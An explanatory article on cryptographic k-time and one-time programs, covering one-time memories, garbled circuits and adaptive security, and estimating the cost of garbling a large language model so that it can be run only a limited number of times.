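# k-Time Programs: Cryptographic Limits on How Often a Released Program or AI Model Can Be Run

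## What a k-time program promises and why software alone cannot deliver it

A k-time program is one that its owner can give to someone else, who can run it on at most k inputs of their choice and learns nothing about its code beyond the k results. A one-time program is the case where k is 1. Both ideas come from cryptography, where *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) described a black box that works a fixed number of times and then "self destructs". The limit applies only to the number of runs, so the holder can use all k in a minute or keep the last one for ten years.

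Without k-time programs, the owner of a valuable program, such as a pricing formula or a trained AI model, usually has two ways to let someone else use it. The owner can ship the program, but the recipient can then keep it, copy it, take it apart and run it without limit. Or the owner can keep it on a server and answer queries. The server can reliably count the queries, but it has to be online whenever the user wants an answer, and it sees every input. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) uses a powerful AI model as its example of such a service. It points out that the provider's computation and the communication between the two parties both grow with the number of queries, though in principle the parties need not communicate at all. Hiding the inputs from the server requires an additional technique such as fully homomorphic encryption (computing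 on data without decrypting it), which the paper mentions as an option "at least theoretically".

A k-time program would let the user compute locally, offline and in private, while the owner keeps a cap on use.

### The definition

Goldwasser and colleagues require a one-time program for a function f to have two properties, functionality and one-time secrecy. Functionality means that the program, run once on any input x of the agreed length, returns f(x). One-time secrecy means that no efficient attacker who holds the program can learn more about f than they could from a single pair (x, f(x)) for an x of their choice. An attacker is efficient if their running time grows at most polynomially.

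Secrecy is the harder condition to pin down, because nobody can list everything an attacker might learn. Cryptographers get around this with a simulator. The simulator is an algorithm that never touches the one-time program, neither its code nor any hardware that comes with it. It may ask for the value of f at one input. From that one answer it has to produce the same sort of output that the attacker produces from the real thing. Spelled out, the condition reads:

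- for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program computing some f, the output of A (given the one-time program) and the output of S (given one value of f) are computationally indistinguishable, even to a test that knows f.

"Computationally indistinguishable" means no efficient test can distinguish the two with more than negligible advantage. If S can match A using only one answer, the one-time program gave A nothing useful beyond that answer.

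Suppose a secret function f takes two bits and returns one: 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, 10 gives 1, and 11 gives 0. There are 16 possible tables for such a function. Bob receives a one-time program for f, runs it on 10 and gets 1, which leaves 8 tables that fit. The secrecy requirement is that Bob, whatever he does to the code, learns no more about f than if the owner had just told him that 10 gives 1.

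Now suppose the program leaks, and some clever attack also extracts the row for 01. The attacker prints two rows and both are always right. The simulator must print two rows as well, but it has asked for only one. It has to guess the other, and if the owner picked the table at random the guess is right half the time. A test that knows f can check both rows. The attacker passes every time and the simulator passes half the time, so the test tells them apart easily, and the leaky program fails the definition. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point in a footnote: a simulator with one query cannot imitate an attacker who gets two outputs, so the definition already rules out duplicating the program. The example also shows why the test has to know f. Without the table it could not tell a correct row from a wrong guess. (Real proofs deal with long inputs and a growing security parameter, so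 four rows are only a picture of the argument.)

The simulator also receives the input length, and the running time and memory use on the input it queried, so a one-time program may reveal these. More importantly, the definition allows the permitted answer itself to reveal more about f. For example, if f instead flips the bits of x according to a fixed secret two-bit string s, one answer reveals s and therefore all four rows. A one-time program for this f can therefore satisfy the definition without protecting anything.

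For a k-time program, the simulator gets k queries instead of one, and the holder can choose each input at any time, including after seeing earlier results. Matthew Green (2022) observes in a blog post, also called *One-Time Programs*, that the simplest way to make a k-time program is to hand over several one-time programs for the same function.

### Copy, run, restore

Suppose the owner tries to do all this with software by sending Bob a file that is supposed to work only once. Bob can do the following.

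1. He saves a copy of the file before running it.
2. He runs the program on his first input and writes down the result. Perhaps the program now erases itself, or leaves a "used" marker somewhere on his disk.
3. He wipes the machine, or restores a snapshot of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) that he took before step 2, and puts the saved file back.
4. He runs the program on a second input.

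The run in step 4 starts from exactly the same bits as the run in step 2, so nothing inside the machine shows that an earlier run took place. Functionality requires those bits to give the right answer on whichever input comes first, so they also give Bob the right answer on his second input. He can repeat this as often as he likes, and after four rounds he has the whole table for the toy function. Cryptographers call this a reset attack.

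Most of the obvious repairs fail because Bob can restore a saved copy. A counter inside the file goes back to zero with the file. A marker hidden elsewhere on the disk disappears too, because the snapshot covers the whole disk. Encrypting or scrambling the code does not help, since Bob can copy bits without understanding them. The owner could make the program run only when it reaches the owner's server, which works but means running a server again. Green distinguishes one-time programs from multi-party computation (protocols in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs) on the same grounds, because interaction at each run stops the reset, while a one-time program has to work with no further contact.

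Stronger cryptography does not help either, because Bob can use the program as intended more than once without breaking a cipher or solving a hard problem.

Green's example of a document locked with a four-digit PIN shows how much the run limit matters. If Alice uses ordinary encryption under the PIN, a thief can try all 10,000 possibilities. If she instead puts the document in a one-time program that checks the PIN and releases the text, the thief gets one guess, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If she sends five copies in case the rightful reader mistypes, the thief's chance rises to 5 in 10,000. But if the program is pure software, the thief can reset his machine after each guess until he has tried every PIN, even if the code is perfectly hidden.

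So every construction needs some component that the holder can neither copy nor reset. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a one-time memory, a small device that stores two secrets, gives out the one the user asks for and makes the other unrecoverable. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted execution environment of modern processors, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or change. *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* (Almashaqbeh, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) uses protein samples that are used up when read. Other researchers use quantum states, which in general cannot be copied.

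The quantum case shows that preventing copying is not enough to limit how often a program can be run. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a known attack on any quantum program whose answer is fully determined by the input. The holder runs the program and reads the answer. If the program computes without error, this does not disturb the state, because only one answer was possible. The holder can then run the computation backwards to restore the original program and use it again, without ever copying it.

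### Obfuscation, copy protection and expiry dates

Obfuscation is the closest of a few ideas that people easily confuse with k-time programs. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still runs but its inner workings are hidden. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) precisely defines the ideal version, the "virtual black box", in which anything someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code could also be computed by feeding inputs to a sealed box and looking at the outputs. This definition differs from that of a k-time program only in that the simulator may query the box any number of times. An ideally obfuscated program therefore hides its inner workings but can be run without limit, and Bob can copy the file like any other.

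Barak and colleagues also proved that no obfuscator can achieve this ideal for all programs. They constructed a family of programs whose original source anyone can recover from any working code, but which no efficient algorithm can recover from queries alone. This does not rule out Goldwasser and colleagues' method for turning every program into a one-time program, although that sounds like the stronger promise. The recovery procedure needs complete code that computes the function on every input, and the holder of a one-time program never has that, because the software part does not work without the memory devices.

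Indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker notion that the same paper proposed, remains possible in pure software. It applies to circuits, which are programs written as AND, OR and NOT gates wired together. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, "exactly one of these two bits is 1" can be wired as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". If the author pads the smaller circuit to the size of the larger and obfuscates either one, the recipient cannot tell which wiring the author started from.

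This guarantee does not directly cover circuits that compute different functions, and Barak and colleagues considered its usefulness limited for that reason. They also showed, however, that an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides differences about as well as any other obfuscator could. Some constructions of use-limited programs use it as a component, but it is still very slow. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, who work on making it faster, write in the June 2026 revision of their abstract for *Diamond iO* (2025) that it "remains far from practical".

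Copy protection limits the copying of a program rather than the number of runs. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, asked for a program that lets its owner evaluate f but not make more programs for f. The buyer can run it as often as they like but cannot give a friend a working copy and also keep one. A k-time program can be passed along, but everyone who holds it can run it at most k times in total.

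Ordinary software cannot provide copy protection or k-time programs, because anyone who can read classical information can copy it. Aaronson concludes that classical copy protection is impossible under any computational assumptions. In a model where everyone can use a certain quantum operation as a black box, he shows that quantum states can copy-protect any family of functions that nobody can learn efficiently from inputs and outputs. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) describes a later, conditional result outside such a model, in which a function that nobody can learn from queries still cannot be copy-protected once the attacker holds the actual program.

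An expiry date limits how long a program can be used. A trial version that stops after thirty days needs a clock that the user cannot turn back, or a network connection to one. Quantum cryptographers have studied a more careful version of this idea called secure software leasing, which Almashaqbeh and colleagues describe as letting the user run the program on any input until the lease ends and not afterwards. In both cases the holder can run as many inputs as the hardware allows before the deadline, which can be a large number with enough machines. A k-time program needs no clock, but it also never expires by itself, so a stolen copy could still be run in five years' time if any of its k runs were left.

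### The first uses, and the proposal for AI models

The first application that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss is selling software. A vendor could give prospective customers a preview copy that works only a few times. With ordinary trial software, a determined user can often find and remove the code that counts runs, whereas the proof for k-time programs rules this out. The vendor could also charge by the run without compromising the customer's privacy, because the vendor takes no part in the runs and never sees what the customer did with the program. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that this approach adds complexity and makes distribution harder, since somebody has to ship the memory devices.

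A second use is temporarily delegating a cryptographic power. Alice goes on holiday for September 2008 and wants her assistant Bob to sign and decrypt her e-mail. Giving him her secret key would let him sign as Alice forever. Instead she gives him a stack of one-time programs, each of which handles a single message and only if it is dated that month. She therefore needs a reasonable upper bound on the number of messages to expect. Goldwasser and colleagues write that when she returns in October, she is guaranteed that Bob can no longer sign or decrypt any of her messages.

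That last claim seems a little too strong. The programs check the date written on the message, not the date Bob runs them, so he could still use a leftover program to sign a letter backdated to September. Alice's actual guarantee is a limit on how many such letters can exist, which an obfuscated signing program with the same date check would not give her.

They also considered electronic money. If minting or spending a coin requires running a one-time program, nobody can spend the coin twice. A subway ticket can work similarly. The operator publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Each ticket lets its holder prove at a turnstile, exactly once, that the number has this form, without learning the primes. The researchers suggested using the same mechanism to ensure that voters vote only once, provided that something else stops them from passing their tokens around.

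Almashaqbeh and colleagues applied the idea to AI in the introduction to their 2022 paper on protein-based storage. They suggest that an owner could release "a sensitive and proprietary program (such as a well-trained ML model)" as a k-time program, "potentially preventing" over-use, mission creep and reverse engineering. They do not define these terms, but in the ordinary senses, over-use is running the model more often than the owner agreed to, mission creep is gradually turning a model received for one job to others, and reverse engineering is reconstructing the model from its code or its answers. The word "potentially" is needed because a cap on runs limits over-use by definition but leaves the client free to spend the permitted runs on any job and to learn what they can from the results.

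The paper makes this suggestion in one sentence, as motivation. It constructs a password-protected vault and a general, somewhat relaxed form of one-time program, but applies neither to a neural network. Later, Gupte and colleagues list one-time tokens for large language models among possible future applications. Liu and colleagues add a complication that the 2008 definition does not cover. Each answer in a conversation with a model depends on what came before, whereas every run of a plain k-time program starts afresh. If the user's machine holds the memory of the conversation between runs, a dishonest user could save it and continue the same conversation in two different directions. A hosted service avoids this by keeping the memory on its server, where the user cannot access it.

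## Building one-time programs from garbled circuits and one-time memories

The 2008 method splits a one-time program into a large encrypted file, which Bob can copy as often as he likes, and a set of small memory devices, one for each bit of the input. Each device gives him one of two keys, and together these keys let him run the program on a single input.

### The one-time memory

Besides its two secrets, here the keys k0 and k1, a one-time memory holds one extra bit that starts at 0. When the user enters a bit b, the device goes through three steps:

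1. It checks the extra bit and returns an error if the bit is no longer 0.
2. It sets the extra bit to 1.
3. It reads the key that matches b and outputs it.

The device sets the bit before it outputs the key because, if the order were reversed, Bob could try to cut the power between the two steps and then ask for the other key.

The device never accesses the key that the user did not choose. Goldwasser and colleagues considered having it erase both keys after use, but a chip has to access a memory cell to overwrite it. Chips leak information about the data they process through their power consumption, timing and radio emissions, which are called side channels, so erasing a key might reveal it.

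The design rests on two physical assumptions:

- Memory cells that the device never accesses do not leak. Cells that it does access may leak completely and at once.
- Nobody can tamper with the extra bit, although anyone may read it.

Under these assumptions, only the key Bob asked for can leak, and he was about to receive it anyway. If he could reset the extra bit to 0, he would get both keys.

Goldwasser and colleagues could have used a more capable device than a one-time memory. A chip built to compute f once and then stop would work, but every new program would need its own chip, and each new design would have to be checked for leaks. A shielded general-purpose processor avoids that problem. In a design by Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky, the processor holds a secret key, fetches encrypted instructions one at a time, and decrypts and executes them behind the shield. A counter inside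 the processor can then limit the number of runs. But the processor uses its key at every step, so any leak from its computations exposes the key, which can decrypt everything. Goldwasser and colleagues also thought such processors were far too expensive. That objection is dated, since many processors now include a protected area, but the risk of leaks remains.

A one-time memory does no computing, and the same device works for any program because only its contents change. Its inventors pictured a device as cheap and disposable as the RFID tags in clothing. According to Green, no such product exists, so he and others have tried to imitate it with the hardware inside phones and cloud services.

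### Garbling one gate

The encrypted file is a garbled circuit, which lets someone evaluate a circuit without seeing the values that pass through it. The computer scientist Andrew Yao invented the technique in the 1980s.

Take a single AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire c. For each wire the owner draws two random strings, called labels, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. That makes six labels, A0, A1, B0, B1, C0 and C1, each perhaps 128 bits long. The owner then goes through the four possible inputs and encrypts the correct output label under the two matching input labels:

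| a | b | a AND b | Row in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | C0, encrypted under A0 and B0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C0, encrypted under A0 and B1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C0, encrypted under A1 and B0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | C1, encrypted under A1 and B1 |

Finally the owner shuffles the rows, so that a row's position reveals nothing, and puts only the last column in the file.

Suppose Bob holds A1 and B0. He tries this pair of labels on each row. The encryption includes redundancy, so decrypting with the wrong labels visibly fails, and exactly one row opens, giving him C0. This label looks like a random string and does not reveal whether it stands for 0 or 1. In a larger circuit, wire c leads into another gate, whose rows the owner encrypted under C0 and C1, and Bob continues from gate to gate with one label per wire. For the output wires, the owner adds a list of which label means 0 and which means 1.

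An OR gate would also give four rows of the same length, so the rows do not reveal what kind of gate they encode. The garbled circuit can still reveal the number of gates and the wiring between them. An owner who also needs to hide the wiring can garble a universal circuit, which takes a description of the secret program as part of its input.

### A one-time program for two bits

The toy function from the previous section gives 0 on 00 and 11, and 1 on 01 and 10. It fits in a single gate, so the owner can turn it into a one-time program with two memories.

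1. The owner draws the six labels and writes four encrypted rows as above, except that the rows for 01 and 10 contain C1 and the other two contain C0.
2. The owner shuffles the rows and adds the list that translates C0 and C1 into 0 and 1.
3. The owner loads A0 and A1 into the first memory and B0 and B1 into the second.
4. Bob receives the file and both memories.

To run the program on input 10, Bob enters 1 in the first memory and 0 in the second, and receives A1 and B0. These open one row, which contains C1, and the list translates C1 to 1. If Bob then restores a snapshot of his machine, as in the reset attack, and evaluates the file again, he will get the same answer, because he still has only A1 and B0. The extra bits in the memories stay at 1 whatever he does to his disk.

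The one-time guarantee depends on Bob getting only one label per input wire. Suppose the second memory is faulty and he also obtains B1. With A1 and B0 he opens the row for 10, and with A1 and B1 he opens the row for 11, so he gets two results instead of one. If the first memory fails too, he can open all four rows. In a larger program, each failed memory doubles the number of inputs he can try. If 20 memories out of several thousand fail, he can run the program on about a million inputs.

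If the faulty wire leads into several gates, Bob can also use its 0 label at one gate and its 1 label at another. This lets him test the inside of the circuit on combinations of values that no real input produces. At an AND gate where he holds A0 and both labels of b, both rows decrypt to the same label, so he learns that b doesn't affect that gate's output.

### The input comes last

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this construction does not seem to be enough, even though Yao's method has a security proof and the memories release one label per wire, because of the order in which Bob sees things.

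The standard proof assumes that the user picks an input x before seeing the garbled circuit. The simulator in that proof receives the output f(x) and then builds a fake circuit that produces it. The holder of a one-time program, however, gets the file first and may study it before choosing an input. He may even read some of the memories and try out their labels before choosing which labels to read from the rest. The simulator therefore has to produce the fake file before the input is fixed, and so before it can use its one query to get f(x). For the toy function, it has to commit to an output of 0 or 1, and it will be wrong half the time.

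The difficulty affects the circuit's intermediate values as well as its final output. Barnum, Heath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Garbled Circuits and Garbled RAM from Non-Programmable Random Oracles* that the usual proof replaces the real gates with fake ones, one at a time, and that each fake gate must output the value its wire would carry on input x. If Bob has not chosen x yet, that value is not yet determined.

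Goldwasser and colleagues proposed to solve this by hiding a random mask bit in each memory. The memory gives Bob the same mask bit whichever key he asks for. The owner garbles a modified function that outputs f(x) XORed with all the mask bits (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1). To recover f(x), Bob has to XOR the output with every mask bit, so he has to read every memory.

The masks let the simulator set the output after Bob's input is complete. Say its fake file always yields 0. Bob enters 1 in the first memory, and the simulator returns a label and a random mask bit, say 1. Bob then enters 0 in the second memory. This completes his input, so the simulator uses its query on 10 and gets the answer 1. Since 0 XOR 1 is already 1, it returns 0 as the last mask bit. If the answer had been 0, it would have returned 1. Either way, the bit looks random to Bob and his result is correct.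 For functions with longer outputs, each memory holds a mask as long as the output.

In *Adaptively Secure Garbling with Applications to One-Time Programs and Secure Outsourcing*, Bellare, Hoang and Rogaway (2012) found a gap in Goldwasser and colleagues' original proof and showed that closing it requires changing either the construction or the assumptions.

Their counterexample is a garbling scheme with a deliberate flaw. Alongside the normal garbled circuit, the file contains a random input v, unencrypted. It also contains the circuit's output on the opposite input (v with every bit flipped), encrypted so that only the full set of labels for v opens it. This is harmless if the user chose an input before seeing the file, because an input of n bits has only a 1 in 2^n chance of being v. But the holder of a one-time program can read v first and then run the program on it. He gets f(v), which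 he is entitled to, and also the masked output on the opposite input. By then he has read every memory and knows all the masks, so he can remove them to get a second result.

The example shows that adding masks to a secure garbling scheme does not always produce a secure one-time program. Nobody would garble a circuit the way the example does, though, and it does not break Yao's scheme with masks added. Bellare and colleagues did not consider the gap a major problem for the 2008 work, partly because there was already another way to reach its main result. They told Goldwasser and colleagues, who replied within weeks with a revised manuscript that makes a stronger assumption.

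The original assumption was that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The revised version makes the much stricter assumption that these functions are sub-exponentially hard to invert. The proof can then rely on guessing Bob's entire n-bit input in advance. The guess is right with probability only 1 in 2^n, but if the keys are strong enough, even that rare success would contradict the assumption. This seems inefficient for long inputs, because anyone can guess a κ-bit key with probability 1 in 2^κ, so κ has to be larger than n for the argument to work. An input of 16,000 bits would require keys of more than 16,000 bits, instead of the usual 128 or so.

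Bellare and colleagues offer a repair that needs only ordinary one-way functions. It has two steps:

- The owner encrypts the whole garbled circuit with a one-time pad, a random string of the same length, and releases the pad only along with the input labels. Until then the file is pure noise to Bob, and the simulator can still decide what it will turn out to contain.
- The owner also masks the labels and splits this mask into random shares, one per memory. Bob needs all the shares to recover any usable label, so choosing his input one bit at a time gains him nothing.

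The pad is as long as the garbled circuit, and it now has to be stored in the one-time memories. Splitting the mask then multiplies the amount of protected data by n + 1, which largely defeats the purpose of using small, simple hardware. Bellare and colleagues therefore also give versions in the random-oracle model, where the proof treats a hash function as a perfectly random function that everyone can query. In these versions, a short seed can replace the long pad, which keeps the memories small.

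Barnum and colleagues object to this shortcut because it roughly doubles the computation and because the simulator must choose the hash function's answers, which no fixed function allows. They prove that several widely used garbling schemes are secure without modification when the user chooses the input after seeing the circuit. Their proof still treats the hash function as random but does not let the simulator choose its answers. It covers users who choose the whole input at once, whereas the holder of a one-time program can choose it bit by bit. Bellare and colleagues split a mask over the memories, a technique designed to extend security from the first case to the second. By itself, this adds data in proportion to the labels rather than the circuit.

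Barnum and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, in schemes that use no random oracle, the data withheld until the user has chosen an input must grow at least with the length of the output. A one-time program keeps this data in its one-time memories, so longer outputs require more storage there.

### Security without assumptions, and against the seller

The other route that Bellare and colleagues had in mind comes from *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010), which constructs one-time programs for every efficiently computable function without any computational assumption. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power has only a negligible chance of breaking them. A known variant of Yao's method already provides perfect secrecy for shallow circuits, and the paper builds on it to handle general programs. The construction needs only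 the simplest one-time memories, in which each of the two secrets is a single bit.

Their construction also protects the buyer. Under the 2008 definition, the buyer knows nothing about f except a bound on its size or running time, so the seller has made no promise about what the program does that could be broken. In practice, a buyer usually knows something about the program and wants to be sure of it. Goyal and colleagues mention a poker program, whose user wants to know that it follows the rules and does not rig the cards.

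The construction starts from an interactive protocol that is secure even if either side cheats. It replaces each message the seller would send with a one-time device that computes that message. It then turns each of these complicated devices into a one-time program of its own, built from simple one-time memories.

The timing problem is worse here. Such protocols rely on oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two secrets and a receiver takes one without the sender learning which. The sender normally knows when the receiver has chosen and can wait for that before continuing, but with one-time memories Bob can choose whenever he likes and use the devices out of order. Goyal and colleagues write that this can have a "devastating effect" on security, even for protocols that need no computational assumptions.

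They need a memory that gives out the chosen key together with an extra string r that does not depend on the choice, much like the 2008 mask bits. An honest seller can easily make one. A dishonest seller could store one r with k0 and another with k1, and Bob would not notice, because he only ever sees one side. The solution spreads both the string and the choice over 2κ memories:

1. The seller splits r into 2κ random pieces that combine to give r, and puts one piece in each memory, next to a pair of random passwords.
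2. Bob splits his choice into 2κ random bits whose XOR is his real choice, and enters one bit in each memory.
3. Another device checks the passwords he received and gives him the key for his real choice.
4. A last device, once Bob has shown that he knows r, outputs all 2κ pieces so that he can compare them with his own.

To make r depend on Bob's real choice, the seller would have to rig all 2κ memories. The last device would then have to guess all of Bob's 2κ random bits to produce matching pieces, but it has received only κ bits of information from him. It would therefore almost always fail, and Bob would detect the fraud.

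Goyal and colleagues focus mainly on whether all this is possible and discuss efficiency only briefly. The simpler 2008 construction already provides most of what a vendor needs to protect a program from its users. Protection against the seller would matter more to a customer who has to rely on claims about what a sealed program does.

### What one run costs

The 2008 theorem gives the resources needed to build a one-time program for any program T with n-bit inputs. The security parameter κ sets the length of the keys.

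- The program needs n one-time memories.
- Bob accesses them in one round and can query all of them at the same time.
- The hardware does n·κ steps of work in total, however long T runs.
- The size of the whole package is quasi-linear in T's worst-case running time (proportional to it, apart from logarithmic factors), multiplied by a polynomial in κ.

With 1,000 input bits and κ = 128, the memories do about 128,000 elementary steps in total, whether the program runs for a second or a year. The file has to cover the longest possible run, because a circuit has no loops and the owner has to garble every step that might occur. If a program usually finishes in a second but takes an hour on rare inputs, the owner has to send a file big enough for the hour. Converting a program that jumps around in memory into a circuit adds some overhead. Barnum and colleagues say a program of T steps becomes a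 circuit of about T·log³T·log log T gates.

The shielded processor has the opposite strengths:

| | One-time memories and a garbled circuit | Shielded processor with a counter |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of access to secure hardware | 1 | As many as the program has steps |
| Work inside secure hardware | n·κ | The whole computation |
| Size of the package | Quasi-linear in the worst-case running time | The original program plus a key |

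### From one run to k

When the owner builds a k-time program out of k one-time programs, each one needs a new garbling with its own labels, and so its own file and set of memories. If the owner saved space by sending one garbled circuit with two sets of memories holding the same labels, Bob could enter 0 in the first copy of a memory and 1 in the second to get both labels for that wire. After doing this for every input wire, he could run the program on any input he liked.

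Running a program k times on n-bit inputs then takes n·k one-time memories. A language model reads its input as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and 16 bits are enough to number 65,536 tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens takes 16,000 bits, so a single run needs 16,000 one-time memories. For k = 100, the owner has to supply 1.6 million memories and 100 garbled copies of the model.

Bellare and colleagues treat one-time memory as a single piece of hardware with many numbered locations, each of which Bob can read once, so the 1.6 million pairs of keys don't need separate chips. At 128 bits per key, the pairs take up about 51 megabytes, not counting masks or pads. That much storage is cheap, but it is hard to build 1.6 million bits that nobody can reset, next to 51 megabytes that nobody can read except through the proper interface. The garbled copies of the model are a separate and much larger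 problem.

Bob cannot undo a choice once he has entered it into a one-time memory. If he enters one wrong bit out of 16,000, he has to finish the run with the wrong prompt or abandon it, and either way he has used up one of his 100 runs.

### Could the file be small?

The method's main weakness is the size of the file. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether one could combine a small program with simple hardware. They showed that doing so would also solve a famous open problem of the time, but they did not prove it impossible.

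In secure two-party computation, Alice has a program T and Bob has an input x. They want to exchange messages so that Bob learns only T(x) and Alice learns nothing. Any one-time program gives them a way to do this. Alice compiles T and sends Bob the software but not the hardware. Whenever the software would use the hardware, she and Bob emulate it together using a standard protocol, whose communication grows with the amount of work the hardware would have done. For a one-time memory, this amounts to an oblivious transfer of its two keys.

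The total communication is the size of the one-time program plus a term proportional to the hardware's work. If both were small, Alice and Bob could compute T(x) with communication far below T's running time. In 2008 every known protocol needed at least as much communication as T's running time, so Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that small one-time programs with simple hardware were beyond what anyone then knew how to build. They noted that the need to reduce this communication was one of the main reasons for wanting fully homomorphic encryption, which nobody had yet constructed.

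Cryptographers have since constructed fully homomorphic encryption, which solves the communication problem. Bob encrypts x and sends it to Alice, who runs T on the encrypted input and returns the encrypted result. The messages do not grow with T's running time, so the 2008 argument is no longer a reason to think small one-time programs are out of reach.

Homomorphic encryption alone does not produce a one-time program, because in this exchange Alice has to be present to do the computing. The owner needs succinct garbling, which makes garbled circuits much shorter than Yao's. The thesis *New Ways to Garble Circuits* reports that such schemes exist in theory. They can make the garbled circuit a constant size, whatever the size of the original, either by combining homomorphic encryption with attribute-based encryption (which ties the ability to decrypt to a condition) or by using indistinguishability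 obfuscation, which is still very slow. Practical schemes use only fast symmetric-key operations, but their garbled circuits still grow with the number of gates times the key length.

Recent work has made garbled circuits smaller. According to *Breaking the Ω(|C|κ) Barrier on Garbled Circuit Size* (Li and Song, 2026), their size in the random-oracle model has fallen from about eight key lengths per gate in Yao's scheme to one and a half in a 2021 scheme. Li and Song's own scheme removes most of the remaining dependence on key length but adds a term that grows with the circuit's depth. *A Unified Framework for Succinct Garbling from Homomorphic Secret Sharing* (Ishai, Li and Lin, 2025) reduces the size to about one bit per gate for large circuits. It uses homomorphic secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that parties can compute on separately and is lighter than the tools behind most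 earlier succinct schemes. Using any of these garblings in a one-time program still requires a proof that it stays secure when the user chooses the input after seeing the garbled circuit.

Any one-time program also has a minimum size, whichever garbling scheme it uses. Before Bob uses it, the program must be able to produce f(x) for every x, so the file and the memories together must contain a complete description of f. A constant-size garbling can save space only on the part of the computation that Bob is allowed to know, such as the general layout of a neural network. The package must still contain the secret part, such as the trained weights, and k separate one-time programs contain it k times.

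## What it costs to garble or obfuscate a neural network

With current practical garbling, each AND gate adds 25 to 32 bytes to the encrypted file. A language model with 7 billion weights needs about a trillion AND gates to produce one token, so the file for a single token is tens of terabytes. Some of the later constructions need obfuscation, which is much less developed. Researchers have only tried it on functions with a handful of input bits.

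### The price of one gate

Yao's table has four encrypted rows for every gate, but later garbling schemes need far less data. The biggest reduction comes from free XOR. The owner draws one secret string Δ for the whole circuit and makes the 1 label of every wire equal to its 0 label XORed with Δ. For an XOR gate whose inputs have 0 labels A0 and B0, the owner sets the output's 0 label, C0, to A0 XOR B0. If Bob holds A1 and B0, he XORs them and gets A0 XOR B0 XOR Δ, which is C1. XORing the two labels he holds gives the right output label in all four cases, so the gate needs no rows in the file. NOT gates need no rows either.

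AND gates still cost something. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2014), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, reduced the cost to two ciphertexts, each as long as a label. Their method, half gates, uses a random bit r to split the gate in two:

a AND b = (a AND r) XOR (a AND (r XOR b))

The owner knows the random bit r, and Bob can safely learn r XOR b because r hides b. An AND gate needs only one ciphertext if the owner or Bob knows one of its inputs, so each half needs one, and joining the halves with XOR needs none. With 128-bit labels, a full AND gate therefore takes two 16-byte ciphertexts, or 32 bytes.

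Zahur and colleagues also proved that no practical garbling method known at the time could do better. Rosulek and Roy, in *Three Halves Make a Whole?*, got below this limit by cutting the labels in half and working on the halves separately. Each AND gate in their scheme takes 1.5κ + 5 bits, or just under 25 bytes when κ is 128.

Free XOR makes a faulty one-time memory much more dangerous. If a single memory fails and gives Bob both of its labels, which differ by Δ, he can XOR them to find Δ. He can then compute the opposite of every label he holds and run the program on any input. Without free XOR, the same failure would only double the number of inputs he could try.

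Reusing a garbled circuit for a second run is unsafe, because two inputs that differ in a single bit give Bob both labels for that bit's wire. Each run therefore needs a new garbling, and *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) puts the total data for n runs of a circuit of size C at n·C.

### One token from a model with 7 billion weights

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number. To process one token, it multiplies each weight by another 8-bit number and adds the product to a running sum. This step is called a multiply-accumulate. With ordinary long multiplication, the AND gates add up as follows:

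- Multiplying every bit of one number by every bit of the other takes 64.
- Adding up the eight resulting rows takes seven 8-bit additions. An adder needs one AND gate per bit when XOR is free, which makes 56.
- Adding the 16-bit product to a 30-bit running sum takes about 30. A sum of that size has room for 16,384 products.

That makes 150 AND gates per multiply-accumulate, or 4,800 bytes with half gates. For 7 billion multiply-accumulates, the file is about 34 terabytes. The weights take up 7 gigabytes, so garbling makes the model 4,800 times larger, and the garbled file produces one token. Downloading it at one gigabit per second would take about three days.

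This is a rough estimate. A more efficient multiplier would need fewer gates, but the count leaves out everything in the model except multiplying by weights and adding.

The model also has to process the prompt. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, it goes through its weights about 1,500 times, so the file for one run takes up 50 petabytes. For k = 100, the owner would have to supply 5 exabytes. The file has to cover the full 500 tokens even if the model usually stops after ten.

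Several changes would make the file smaller:

| Method | Data per multiply-accumulate | Data per token |
|---|---|---|
| Half gates | 4,800 bytes | 34 TB |
| Half gates, using the owner's knowledge of the weights | 3,776 bytes | 26 TB |
| Three halves | 3,694 bytes | 26 TB |
| Succinct garbling at one bit per gate | About 63 bytes | About 440 GB |
| Half gates, with one-bit weights and one-bit intermediate values | About 32 bytes | About 224 GB |

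In the second row, each of the first 64 AND gates needs only one ciphertext because the owner knows one of its inputs, a bit of the weight. The fourth row uses Ishai, Li and Lin's theoretical figure of one bit per gate and assumes that XOR gates count too, which brings the total to about 500 gates per multiply-accumulate.

The last row requires a different model. *SOTERIA* (2020) describes how to design neural networks that can be garbled efficiently. Its weights take only two values, so multiplying by a weight becomes an XNOR gate (an XOR with its output flipped), which adds nothing to the garbled circuit's size and does not reveal the weight. If the intermediate values are also single bits, the circuit only has to count the 1s, which takes about one AND gate per weight. These networks are less accurate. Making them larger can recover some accuracy but requires more computation. Even if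 a language model worked well in this form, each token would need about 224 gigabytes.

### Garbling numbers instead of bits

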